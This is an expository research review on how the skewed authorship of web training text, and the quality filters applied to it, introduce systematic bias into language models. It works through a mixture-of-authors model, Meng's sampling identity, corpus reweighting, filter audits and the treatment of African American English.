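# Unrepresentative authorship of training text as a source of systematic error in language models

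## How the choice of authors becomes an error in the model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, to predict the next piece of a text. A program that predicts well can also answer questions, translate letters and summarise articles, because these are all ways of continuing a text. Most of the corpus comes from the open web, and the people who publish there are a small and unusual part of humanity. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in social research, describes the dominant views in such corpora as those of English-speaking, educated and affluent populations. It predicts that models will simulate rural people and speakers of minority languages less accurately, and likens the problem to a faulty sampling frame, the list from which a pollster picks people to interview.

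Authorship skew is the difference between the people who wrote the corpus and the model's target population, the people it ought to speak for, describe or serve. The target population depends on the model's use. It consists of voters when the model forecasts an election and claimants when it explains a benefit scheme, so the same corpus can be adequate for one purpose and badly skewed for another.

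### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Repeating this many times produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches more than grammar. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Barack Obama, and continuing a quarrel on a web forum requires some model of the people in it, including their aims and ways of writing.

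Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better.

A language model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A learned concept is a pattern in that activity that represents something, such as a dialect or a value, and shapes the answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) cites earlier work in which character traits corresponded to directions in the space of these numbers and post-training pushed models along those directions, often unexpectedly. Marks and colleagues collect evidence that concepts formed in pretraining survive post-training. Tools that split a base model's activity into separate features usually also work on the post-trained model. When researchers artificially switched on a feature that responds to sarcasm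 in human writing, the assistant became sarcastic.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account covers. If it is broadly right, post-training mostly selects from material that the corpus's writers supplied. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to values. On this view, an assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers and inherits its values from whatever those fragments contain.

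### Why the best predictor copies the mix of its authors

Write x for a prompt and y for a possible continuation. In the corpus, y follows x with some frequency P(y|x). The model assigns it a probability q(y|x). The training penalty for each continuation is −log q(y|x), which is large when the model gave a low probability to what came next. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty for prompt x splits into two parts:

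−Σ P(y|x) log q(y|x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x) + Σ P(y|x) log [P(y|x) ÷ q(y|x)]

with each sum running over all continuations y. Nothing the model does affects the first part. The second part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it reaches zero only when q equals P. The lowest possible penalty therefore goes to the model that reproduces the frequencies of the corpus exactly.

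Now sort the authors into groups g, by region, say, or by age. Let p_g(y|x) be the probability that an author from group g continues x with y, and let P(g|x) be the probability that a text beginning with x came from group g. The ordinary rule for adding up probabilities gives

q(y|x) = Σ P(g|x) p_g(y|x), summed over the groups g.

The best predictor of a corpus is a weighted average of the best predictors for each group of its authors. Given text x, the weight on group g is P(g|x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the group's share of the corpus multiplied by the probability that the group would have written x.

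In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the same formula with an integral over the hidden states of individual speakers, such as their beliefs and goals. They state that with enough data and complete training, the model approaches the distribution of the corpus, and that it approaches the distribution of human language only if the corpus is representative. The training objective contains no term for people missing from the text.

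Base models seem to come close to the ideal, though no real model reaches it. Kang and colleagues had seven openly available models continue human conversations, using versions from before and after post-training. If a model matches human writers, their sentences should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was roughly true of the base models. For the post-trained versions, their own output was very predictable and the human sentences were much less so. Kang and colleagues argue for using base models to simulate people, and the models they tested are small by current standards, but the comparison is still fair because both versions of each model share the same pretraining.

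### A corpus of a thousand authors

Suppose a thousand authors have written on a question with two answers, A and B. Eight hundred live in cities, and 70% of them favour A. Two hundred live in the country, and 20% of them favour A. In total, 600 authors favour A (560 from cities and 40 from the country) and 400 favour B.

A base model trained on their texts gives A a probability of 60%. If a developer samples the model's answers according to their probabilities, it produces A six times in ten. If the developer always selects the most likely answer, the model produces A every time, and the views of 400 authors never appear in the output. This would happen even if the corpus were perfectly representative.

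Authorship skew adds a separate error. If the target population is half urban and half rural, its true support for A is 45% (half of 70% plus half of 20%), so most people favour B. The model's probability for A is 15 points too high, and choosing the most likely answer now yields the minority view every time. Adding another million authors in the same proportions would not change these figures.

This applies to the default answer, which a model gives when the prompt does not specify whose view, place or time is meant. A clue about the author changes P(g|x). If the prompt contains a word that country authors use ten times as often as city authors, and the word has no other bearing on the question, the odds of a country author rise from 200 to 800 up to 2,000 to 800, a probability of about 71%. The probability of A then falls to 34% and B becomes the most likely answer, even though the model's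 parameters have not changed.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why models are easy to divert. In its example, the corpus mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt could make the model write like Reddit. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, reports a theoretical result that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any single component of its mixture.

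Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such cues in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with each document's web address placed in front of it, but left the addresses out for the last tenth of training. On a test of common-sense questions, the finished model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. A model trained in the ordinary way gained almost nothing from addresses made up to suit each test, although starting from Wikipedia's address made its writing less toxic. A cue seems to help only to the extent that training has linked it to a kind of source.

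### Random and systematic error

A random error changes direction from sample to sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A systematic error goes in the same direction each time, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for research on online behaviour, likewise divides sampling error into a random part (variance) and a systematic part (bias). It treats coverage error separately, as error that exists before sampling because the list to draw from leaves people out.

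Training might filter out factual mistakes, since authors who are wrong are often wrong in different ways. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that merely copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

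When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, which indicates some filtering, though smaller models showed none. When every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, models of four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Comparing solutions of equal length removed about half of the shortfall below 50% and left scores between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models had more or less copied the mix in their training data. A consistent false rule did not always have this effect, since one of a different construction left the correct answer at 55.6%. Arithmetic also differs greatly from opinion or custom. But a misconception shared by a whole group of authors resembles the single false rule much more than it resembles scattered slips, so this evidence gives little reason to expect training to remove it.

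### How large the error can be: Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what an unrepresentative sample costs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of N people, of whom n end up in the data. The error is the average in the data minus the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population that the data cover, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data (1 for yes, 0 for no). It is positive when people with higher answers are more likely to be included.

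The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were collected. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of answer and inclusion divided by n/N. Writing that covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations gives the three terms.

If the data cover a tenth of the population, n/N is 0.1 and the middle term is √9 = 3. With ρ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the value for a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. This small correlation means that people who would answer yes have an 11.5% chance of being in the data, compared with 8.5% for people who would answer no.

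A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of 0.5/√m, which equals 0.075 when m is about 44. The data are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 44 people, for any n that is a tenth of the population. With 23 million records from a population of 230 million, the conventional margin of error would be about 0.02 percentage points, but the estimate would be off by 7.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, since more data narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

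Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ to around 1/√N, which is less than one in ten thousand for the American electorate. Nothing keeps ρ that small when people select themselves. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 presidential election to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate based on answers from about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, has the same average squared error as one based on a random sample of about 400.

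Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has the same value for inclusion. Meng could estimate it because an election later reveals the true figure. For most questions a language model answers, no later event does this.

### Where a corpus differs from a survey

Unlike a survey that counts each person once, a corpus gives people more weight the more text they write. Someone who posts every day for ten years counts for more than someone who wrote one letter to a newspaper, and copies of their pages add to that weight. Meng's paper gives a version of the identity for unequal weights, in which the middle term grows with the spread of the weights. If a tenth of the population is covered and the standard deviation of the weights is three times their average, which is not extreme for online posting, the middle term rises from 3 to about 10. The error therefore more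 than triples if the correlation stays the same.

Survey respondents also answer the question the pollster asks, whereas authors write what they like, including fiction, advertising and sarcasm, and most write nothing on most questions. The identity holds only where the recorded answers can be trusted. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had applied Meng's method to vaccination surveys, argues that the framework covers only one source of survey error, biased sampling. The other sources are probably large for text, so the identity is more useful as a warning about scale than for calculating a particular model's error.

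A language model also has an advantage over a survey average, which combines the groups into one number from which their separate answers can't be recovered. The model has a different distribution for every prompt and may keep the groups separate internally. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to think so. It treats text as the product of hidden concepts and derives, for a model with enough data and capacity, a direct link between the model's internal activity and the probabilities of those concepts given the prompt. If one of the concepts is the kind of person writing, a prompt that points to a particular group can make the model more likely to give that group's answers.

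### Weighting and its two conditions

Pollsters correct a skewed sample by counting some people more heavily than others. The weight for group g is

w_g = target share ÷ corpus share

In the example above, each city author gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each country author gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted support for A is then 45%, the true figure. Reweighting a language model's training text works similarly. The model is shown some kinds of existing text more often, or they are counted more heavily, than their share of the corpus would dictate.

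Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) explain in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for adjusting survey samples, that weighting works only if every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the sample. If a survey of North America interviews only people in the United States, for example, no adjustment will make it represent Canada. Likewise, a group must have written some of the texts in a corpus, because weighting can't make up for texts that aren't there.

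The other condition is that, within each group, the people in the sample resemble those outside it. Suppose that only a tenth of country people write online, and that 20% of these writers favour A, compared with 40% of the rest. True support for A among country people is then 38%, and support in a target population split evenly between city and country is 54%. The unweighted corpus gave 60%, 6 points too high. The weighted corpus gives 45%, which is 9 points too low and puts the wrong answer ahead. Weighting has therefore increased the error, and the corpus contains no data that would reveal this.

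The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 was skewed both by whom it asked and by who replied. The magazine drew on its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which underrepresented poorer voters. It received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won about three fifths of the vote. Sarig and colleagues add that, according to later research, the bigger problem was who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more eager to respond.

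Weighting loses information even when both conditions hold. By the usual survey formula, a thousand authors with weights of 0.625 and 2.5 provide as much information as 640 authors with equal weights. If only twenty of the thousand had lived in the country, each would need a weight of 25, and the thousand would be worth only about 78, because the personal quirks of those twenty would shape the estimate for half the population.

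### Representative of what?

The weighting formula needs a target share, and a corpus does not supply one. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that developers have mostly not asked what the target should be. In their view, every language model represents particular varieties of language, whether or not anyone chose them. A variety is a population of texts that share some outside circumstance: who produced them (dialect), in what social setting (register) and when (period). Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are a variety, and so is English as a whole.

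Any corpus represents some variety of language, even if only the smallest one that contains all its texts, though it may represent that variety badly. The linguist Sean Trott, in a commentary on the paper, imagines a corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news since 1987 and 20% social media posts. Calling a model trained on this corpus a model of "English" hides all three choices. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott also asks people who call for more representative data what the data should represent.

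Grieve and colleagues answer that developers should name the target variety and then deliberately sample its dialects and registers. They trace two kinds of harm to a mismatch between the training text and that variety. A model trained only on American English is likely to misinterpret a British writer's use of *boot* or *underground*, and so serve that writer worse. A model may also portray a group badly because the training text contains too little of the group's own writing about itself. The case for the first harm is strong, since word meanings differ between dialects. The paper argues for the second but reports no experiment in which adding a group's own writing reduced stereotypes about it.

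They also concede that a faithful sample reproduces a society's faults. Some English writing is racist, so a model trained on a balanced sample of English will sometimes be racist too. In such cases, they would let developers weight the corpus towards views the society wishes to encourage. This is a different aim from accuracy, and someone has to decide which views those are. When little text exists in a variety, they suggest combining text from neighbouring varieties, for instance one corpus in the right dialect and another in the right register. This assumes that the missing variety lies between the available ones.

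### A skewed default answer and a skewed concept

Authorship skew can enter the mixture formula in two places. One is P(g|x), the weight that each group receives. If only the weights are off, the model has learned each group's answers correctly but gives some of them too much weight when the prompt doesn't indicate whose view is meant, so its default answer is skewed. The other is p_g(y|x), the model's version of what a group would write. Suppose the country authors wrote so little that the model formed its concept of rural people largely from what city authors said about them. A prompt that asks for a rural view might then produce A 5% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Because the learned concept itself is skewed, a cue to the author brings out the distortion instead of correcting it.

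Three expectations follow for what happens when someone tries to remove a skew, and actual cases can test them:

- The skew can be corrected in the corpus. The missing group has written enough, and its writers resemble the rest of the group. A model trained on a different mix, whether through reweighting or through curation (choosing, removing or newly collecting text), should then err less on the same prompts, with no hint about whose view is wanted. Much depends on what developers discarded earlier, since a quality filter, the rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages to keep, may have removed text that exists.
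- The model has learned the groups separately, and only the default answer needs changing. Naming the group, or writing in its manner, should then bring out answers that match what its members say when asked. A better prompt or some post-training would be enough, and retraining on a new corpus would be an expensive way to get the same result.
- The skew is built into the learned concepts, or the needed text does not exist. Cues should then produce caricature or guesswork. Reweighting would repeat the same thin or second-hand material, and post-training would draw on the same faulty concept. The remaining course is to collect new writing or speech from the people concerned, while there are still people to ask.

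The first two can both be true, because a model that keeps its groups apart will usually respond both to a new mix and to a cue. A skewed concept is harder to tell from a skewed default, since both may produce similar answers to an ordinary prompt. To distinguish them, researchers must either compare the model's answers with the group's own, gathered independently of the corpus, or examine the model's internal activity directly.

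## Web crawls and quality filters: whose pages are kept

A person's words reach a language model only if the person is online, publishes where a crawler (a program that copies web pages by following links) can find the text, and writes something that passes the developers' filters. Each step excludes a larger share of some groups than of others, and even modest differences can multiply into a large one. Suppose city and country people are equally numerous, but city people are 1.3 times as likely to be online, 1.5 times as likely to publish if they are, and 1.5 times as likely to get a page through the filter. The corpus then contains almost three city pages for every country page.

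### From going online to being linked

The figure of 1.3 is real, and the other two are illustrative. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 82% of the world's urban residents use the internet, compared with 63% of rural residents, a ratio of 1.3. Worldwide, 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are not. The largest gap is by income, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. The gap between men and women is smaller, at 79% to 74%.

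Not everyone who is online writes text. Anderson (2026), in *Online Community and Connection in America*, found that nearly four in ten US adults belong to an online community, such as a Facebook group or a Reddit forum, but members need not write anything. Wikipedia, which developers use in almost every corpus, has far fewer contributors. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, report that a little over 600,000 accounts made at least one edit in the past 30 days. That is about one account for every ten thousand internet users, and 45% of the accounts work on the English edition. Even a large edition may have few authors. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest number of articles because a linguist's program generates them automatically.

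Wikipedia's editors are mostly men. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a worldwide survey in which 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, with more than one answer allowed. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that rural people are less likely to edit, that a small number of editors write most of the content, and that an Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in the English edition are US presidents.

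Reddit, a site of discussion forums, shapes corpora through its links as well as its posts. To train GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users decided which pages were kept. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016, when 71% of users were male, 59% were under 30, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. The audience has since broadened. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,022 US adults, as reported by the trade magazine JCK, 29% of men and 23% of women used Reddit, which would make men about 56% of American users. Only 15% of people with no more than a high school education used the site. However, these figures include people who only read Reddit, and a corpus still contains the pages that earlier users chose.

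Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the GPT-2 corpus, supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources, and most of the other large sources were also British and American news sites.

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, covers much more of the web, and many developers take their web text from it. But pages that nobody links to are hard for crawlers to find, and some publishers block crawlers.

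### How a filter scores a page

Much of a raw crawl is text that developers don't want, such as privacy policies repeated across many sites, pornography and hate speech. To filter it out for GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to distinguish trusted sources from ordinary crawled pages. The trusted sources were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

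Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this quality filter from its published description. They took 80 million words from each of the three trusted sources and 240 million from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier counts the words and short phrases in a text and computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the count for one word or phrase, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until trusted texts score close to 1 and crawled texts close to 0. The rebuilt classifier classified 91.7% of new texts correctly. A developer scores every crawled page and keeps the high-scoring ones or, as OpenAI did, selects pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be chosen.

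If the two training sets contain equal numbers of texts, the best possible score for a text is t ÷ (t + c), where t is the probability of that text among the trusted sources and c is its probability in the crawl. A text four times as probable among the trusted sources as in the crawl scores 0.8. The score therefore measures resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular news. The training data contain no information about whether a page is accurate, well argued or useful.

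### High school newspapers under the GPT-3 filter

To find out whose writing such a filter keeps, Gururangan and colleagues compared texts of the same kind from authors in different circumstances. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, ran them through the rebuilt filter and averaged the scores for each school. For 968 of the schools, they could add official data on the school and census data on the surrounding area.

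Scores were higher in richer, better educated and more urban places. Because these traits go together, the researchers used regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, a school in a wholly urban county scored about 7 points higher than one in a wholly rural county. Scores rose by 1 point when the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 percentage points, when local home values doubled, or when the number of pupils quadrupled.

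Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school of 2,000 pupils in a wholly urban county, where 65% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 15 points higher than a school of 250 pupils in a wholly rural county, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. All the measured traits together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural papers score well and many urban ones badly.

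Subject matter had a larger effect than place. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The main comparison of schools does not hold subject constant, so wealthy urban areas may score higher partly because of what their students write about. Rural pages are at a disadvantage either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can correct an imbalance of subjects by sampling more pages on the neglected ones, but this would not remove a penalty on the writing itself, which would apply within every subject.

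The sample also leaves out schools that could not run a website, and student journalism is an unusual kind of text. The study showed that a standard filter ranks writing partly by the social position of its authors. It did not train a language model on the filtered text, so it could not measure how filtering affects a model's answers.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

Web pages rarely contain reliable information about their authors, which makes a general audit difficult. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses the pages on which website owners describe themselves. Its dataset contains these descriptions for 10.3 million English-language websites, plus one other page from each site, all taken from copies of Common Crawl made between 2020 and 2023. Software extracted each site's subject, its likely country and, for individuals, the roles they claimed, such as "teacher"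 or "mother". Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and the most common country was the United States.

The researchers ran the second page from each site through six quality filters and four programs that detect whether a page is in English. For most of the filters, they asked which groups would lose the largest share of their pages if a developer removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, and which would keep the largest share if a developer kept only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter that treated all groups alike would remove or keep about 10% of each group's pages. The table shows the most extreme roles for four of the quality filters.

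| Trusted text the filter learned from | Role with most pages in the top tenth | Role with most pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

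Each filter's scores closely reflect the trusted text it was trained on. The filter trained on Reddit-linked text gave high scores to pages by game developers, data scientists and software engineers, while the Wikipedia filter gave high scores to pages by composers, conductors and sopranos. The Wikipedia filter also removed about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". Across the filters trained on trusted text, more prestigious occupations tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak.

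One of the six quality filters used fixed rules that DeepMind had written for its model Gopher. The rules covered length, repetition, symbols and common words, and they removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the fashion and shopping groups, they often found lists of product names and specifications from sites that relied on pictures. Removing such pages probably makes a language model only slightly worse, if at all, and a high removal rate alone is not evidence of harm.

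The losses by region are harder to excuse. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. The sites' subjects explained some of the difference, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all four programs after the researchers controlled for subject. Foreign names of people, places and products caused the programs to misclassify English text as foreign, and pages that mixed English with another language received low scores. The true loss is probably larger, since the researchers had already excluded pages that a first check rated as unlikely to be English.

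Other results suggest that filters do not simply reward privilege. A country's filter scores were not significantly related to its national income. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages, which surprised the researchers because organisations can pay for editing. Subject matter generally influenced the scores more than region or type of author did. *AboutMe* therefore supports the school newspaper finding about social position, but suggests that much of the effect works through what people write about.

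### Filters since 2025

Many recent filters are trained on ratings of pages instead of on a set of trusted sources. The best documented is the one behind FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of English web text. Its makers had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate pages for educational quality, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a rival corpus, reports that a cut-off of 3 reduces the starting corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, or about 9% of its original size, and a cut-off of 2 reduces it to 5.4 trillion.

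Other projects have adopted the same classifier. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among its English sources, along with a corpus that another classifier selected for structured and knowledge-rich text. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training a small model, reports raising the cut-off from 2.75 to 3.2 for the later stage of training. The leading companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to rebuild them.

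Replacing trusted sources with a language model's ratings could help or hurt neglected authors, and only an audit could show which. A farmer's clear explanation of soil drainage might earn a good rating even if it reads nothing like Wikipedia. But the rating model learned what an educational page looks like from earlier web text and may have absorbed the same preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review from May, still relies on the studies of 2022 and 2024 for its account of whom quality filters exclude, and no one appears to have repeated either study on the newer filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025) did test quality filters on African American English.

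*SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a family of small models, describes training one test model on FineWeb-Edu and another on DCLM, a filtered web corpus with more conversational text, using 350 billion tokens for each. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on three tests of school and academic knowledge, while the DCLM model did better on two tests of common sense about everyday situations. This is some indirect evidence that selecting for educational value removes some of the text from which models learn about everyday life.

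### Whether experts should count for more

Developers can reply that they filter to build a useful model, not to poll opinion, and that on a factual question the model should give the correct answer, whatever most people believe. Suppose experts write a tenth of the text on some medical question and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 60% of the time. A model that copies this mix gives the correct answer with a probability of 63%. If experts write half of the text, the probability rises to 75%. Krestnikov's experiments strengthen the argument, because his small models mostly failed to filter out errors that followed a consistent rule. Choosing better-informed authors might therefore remove a widespread misconception that training would not.

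This is a good argument for overrepresenting experts. It justifies existing filters only if they select experts, and there is little good evidence that the GPT-3 filter does. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between their scores. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the essay question affected those scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

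*AboutMe* similarly found that newspaper correspondents had the highest scores under the GPT-3 filter and home inspectors the lowest, though a home inspector presumably knows more about damp walls than a correspondent does. Many inspectors' pages may be advertisements that contain little useful information, and the study did not measure how informative the pages were. But a filter that learns from word counts can distinguish an inspector's advertisement from an inspector's advice only by how closely each resembles the trusted sources.

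There is better evidence that the newer filters are useful, since FineWeb-Edu improved results on academic tests. But those tests mostly cover textbook knowledge, so they don't show whether a model has lost knowledge that people seldom write up in that form. Heavier filtering can also make a model worse by developers' own measures, as aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter did in an experiment by Leo Gao (2021), cited by Gururangan and colleagues.

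The argument for favoring expert authors also applies to only part of what a model learns from a page. A doctor's article on childhood fever, written in formal English, may give the correct dose of a medicine and also imply that parents should be strict about bedtimes. Medical training is a reason to trust the doctor on the dose. On bedtimes, other parents' views deserve to be heard as much as the doctor's, and the target population is the families who will ask about bedtimes. The formal style is no more correct than the way those families write, and a model that has seen little of their writing may misunderstand their questions. A filter keeps or discards whole pages, so a developer who uses it to get more of the doctor's facts also gets more of the doctor's norms and style. The GPT-3 filter's penalty for "I" and "you" falls on the kind of writing in which people describe their own lives.

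### Restoring what filters removed

Skew from filtering should be among the easiest kinds to correct in the corpus, because the discarded pages still exist. Lowering the FineWeb-Edu cut-off from 3 to 2 brings back about 4 trillion tokens. A developer could also set separate cut-offs for different subjects, so that pages about house repairs are ranked against one another instead of against news, or check for English one paragraph at a time so that bilingual pages are kept. *SmolLM2* reports that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM almost matched the better corpus on most of the tests, which suggests that developers can include a wider range of text without losing much academic knowledge. Neither audit included training a model to test whether this would also make its default answers fairer to the people whose pages were filtered out.

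Changing the filter can restore pages it rejected, such as a rural school's newspaper that scored badly, but it cannot recover writing lost at earlier stages, such as the newspaper of a school that never had a website.

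## African American English from corpus to reward model

African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people speak and sometimes write. It has more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six language models. It has its own grammar. "He be working" means he works regularly, "he at home" needs no "is", and a second negative, as in "I ain't seen nobody", reinforces the first. Researchers have tested how models handle it at every stage of training, from the pretraining corpus to the reward models, which score answers during post-training.

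### Writing by speakers and writing that imitates them

*Data Caricatures* searched 12 open corpora for African American English, using a classifier trained on Twitter to recognize wording typical of African American users. In the general corpora, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents matched. In FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational value, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. If the dialect has 30 million speakers, they are about 0.5% of the world's internet users. But speakers write much of their text in standard American English, so the dialect's share of a corpus should probably be below 0.5%, though the right target is unclear.

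The classifier was often wrong. Three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked from C4, a widely used web corpus. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true shares may therefore be even lower, although the classifier could also have missed pages that mix a little dialect into standard English.

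Many of the remaining texts were probably not written by speakers of the dialect either. Of the texts in the filtered version of C4 where annotators found the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written. Others came from company accounts trying to sound casual ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users who exaggerated the dialect. Annotators can be wrong about this, and in an earlier study they rated 21% of genuine human texts in the dialect as unnatural or not human-written. But the error rate would have to be much higher to explain the whole 51%.

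About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked from C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Speakers of the dialect wrote many of those lyrics, but lyrics are a performance, and the same people would not use that style for everyday questions, such as asking about a blood test.

The model gets no label for who wrote a page in training, so it has to learn what a group would write (p_g in the mixture formula) from any text with the group's features. Suppose that 5% of speakers' texts and 45% of imitators' texts boast about money, and that the corpus contains equal numbers of each. A model continuing a text in the dialect will then boast about money 25% of the time, five times as often as speakers do. Showing the model every text in the dialect ten times as often would not change this figure. To lower it, a developer would have to separate the speakers' writing from the imitations.

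Filters also remove more of the dialect than of standard English. Of the 16 filters in the study, 13 gave web pages in standard English higher average scores than pages in the dialect. C4's block list, which drops any page containing a listed offensive word, removed 37% of the documents classified as African American English, compared with 8% of all documents, by the study's counts. Some of this loss does no harm, because the list also removed many pages that the annotators thought unsuitable for a model to imitate.

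However, looser filters would not bring in much everyday speech, mainly because few transcripts of real conversations in the dialect are online. Eleven of the 16 filters scored such transcripts higher than tweets or lyrics. A developer who wants these transcripts has to collect them.

### The same question in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models process texts that mean the same thing in both dialects. Yang checked the meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, tweets in African American English and people's standard rewrites of them scored 0.92 on average. Passages that a rule-based program had converted into the dialect scored above 0.98, and unrelated texts scored about 0.41. The pairs are clearly close in meaning, though these scores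 could fail to reflect a small difference that matters in a logic puzzle.

Yang gave eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, in standard English and in versions rewritten by speakers of African American English. Every model scored lower on the dialect versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when told to reason step by step, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, giving about a third more wrong answers.

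One possible cause of the accuracy gap is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It may split "buildin'" into three tokens but keep "building" as one, and African American English needs slightly more tokens per word. To test this, Yang gave nine models the problems one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so tokenization of the questions does not explain it. However, these models had been trained on ordinary tokens, and a model trained on single characters might behave differently.

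Yang then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to identify a question's dialect from a model's internal activity just before the model answered. The classifier was at least 99% accurate for all nine models, and at least 86% accurate when they read single characters.

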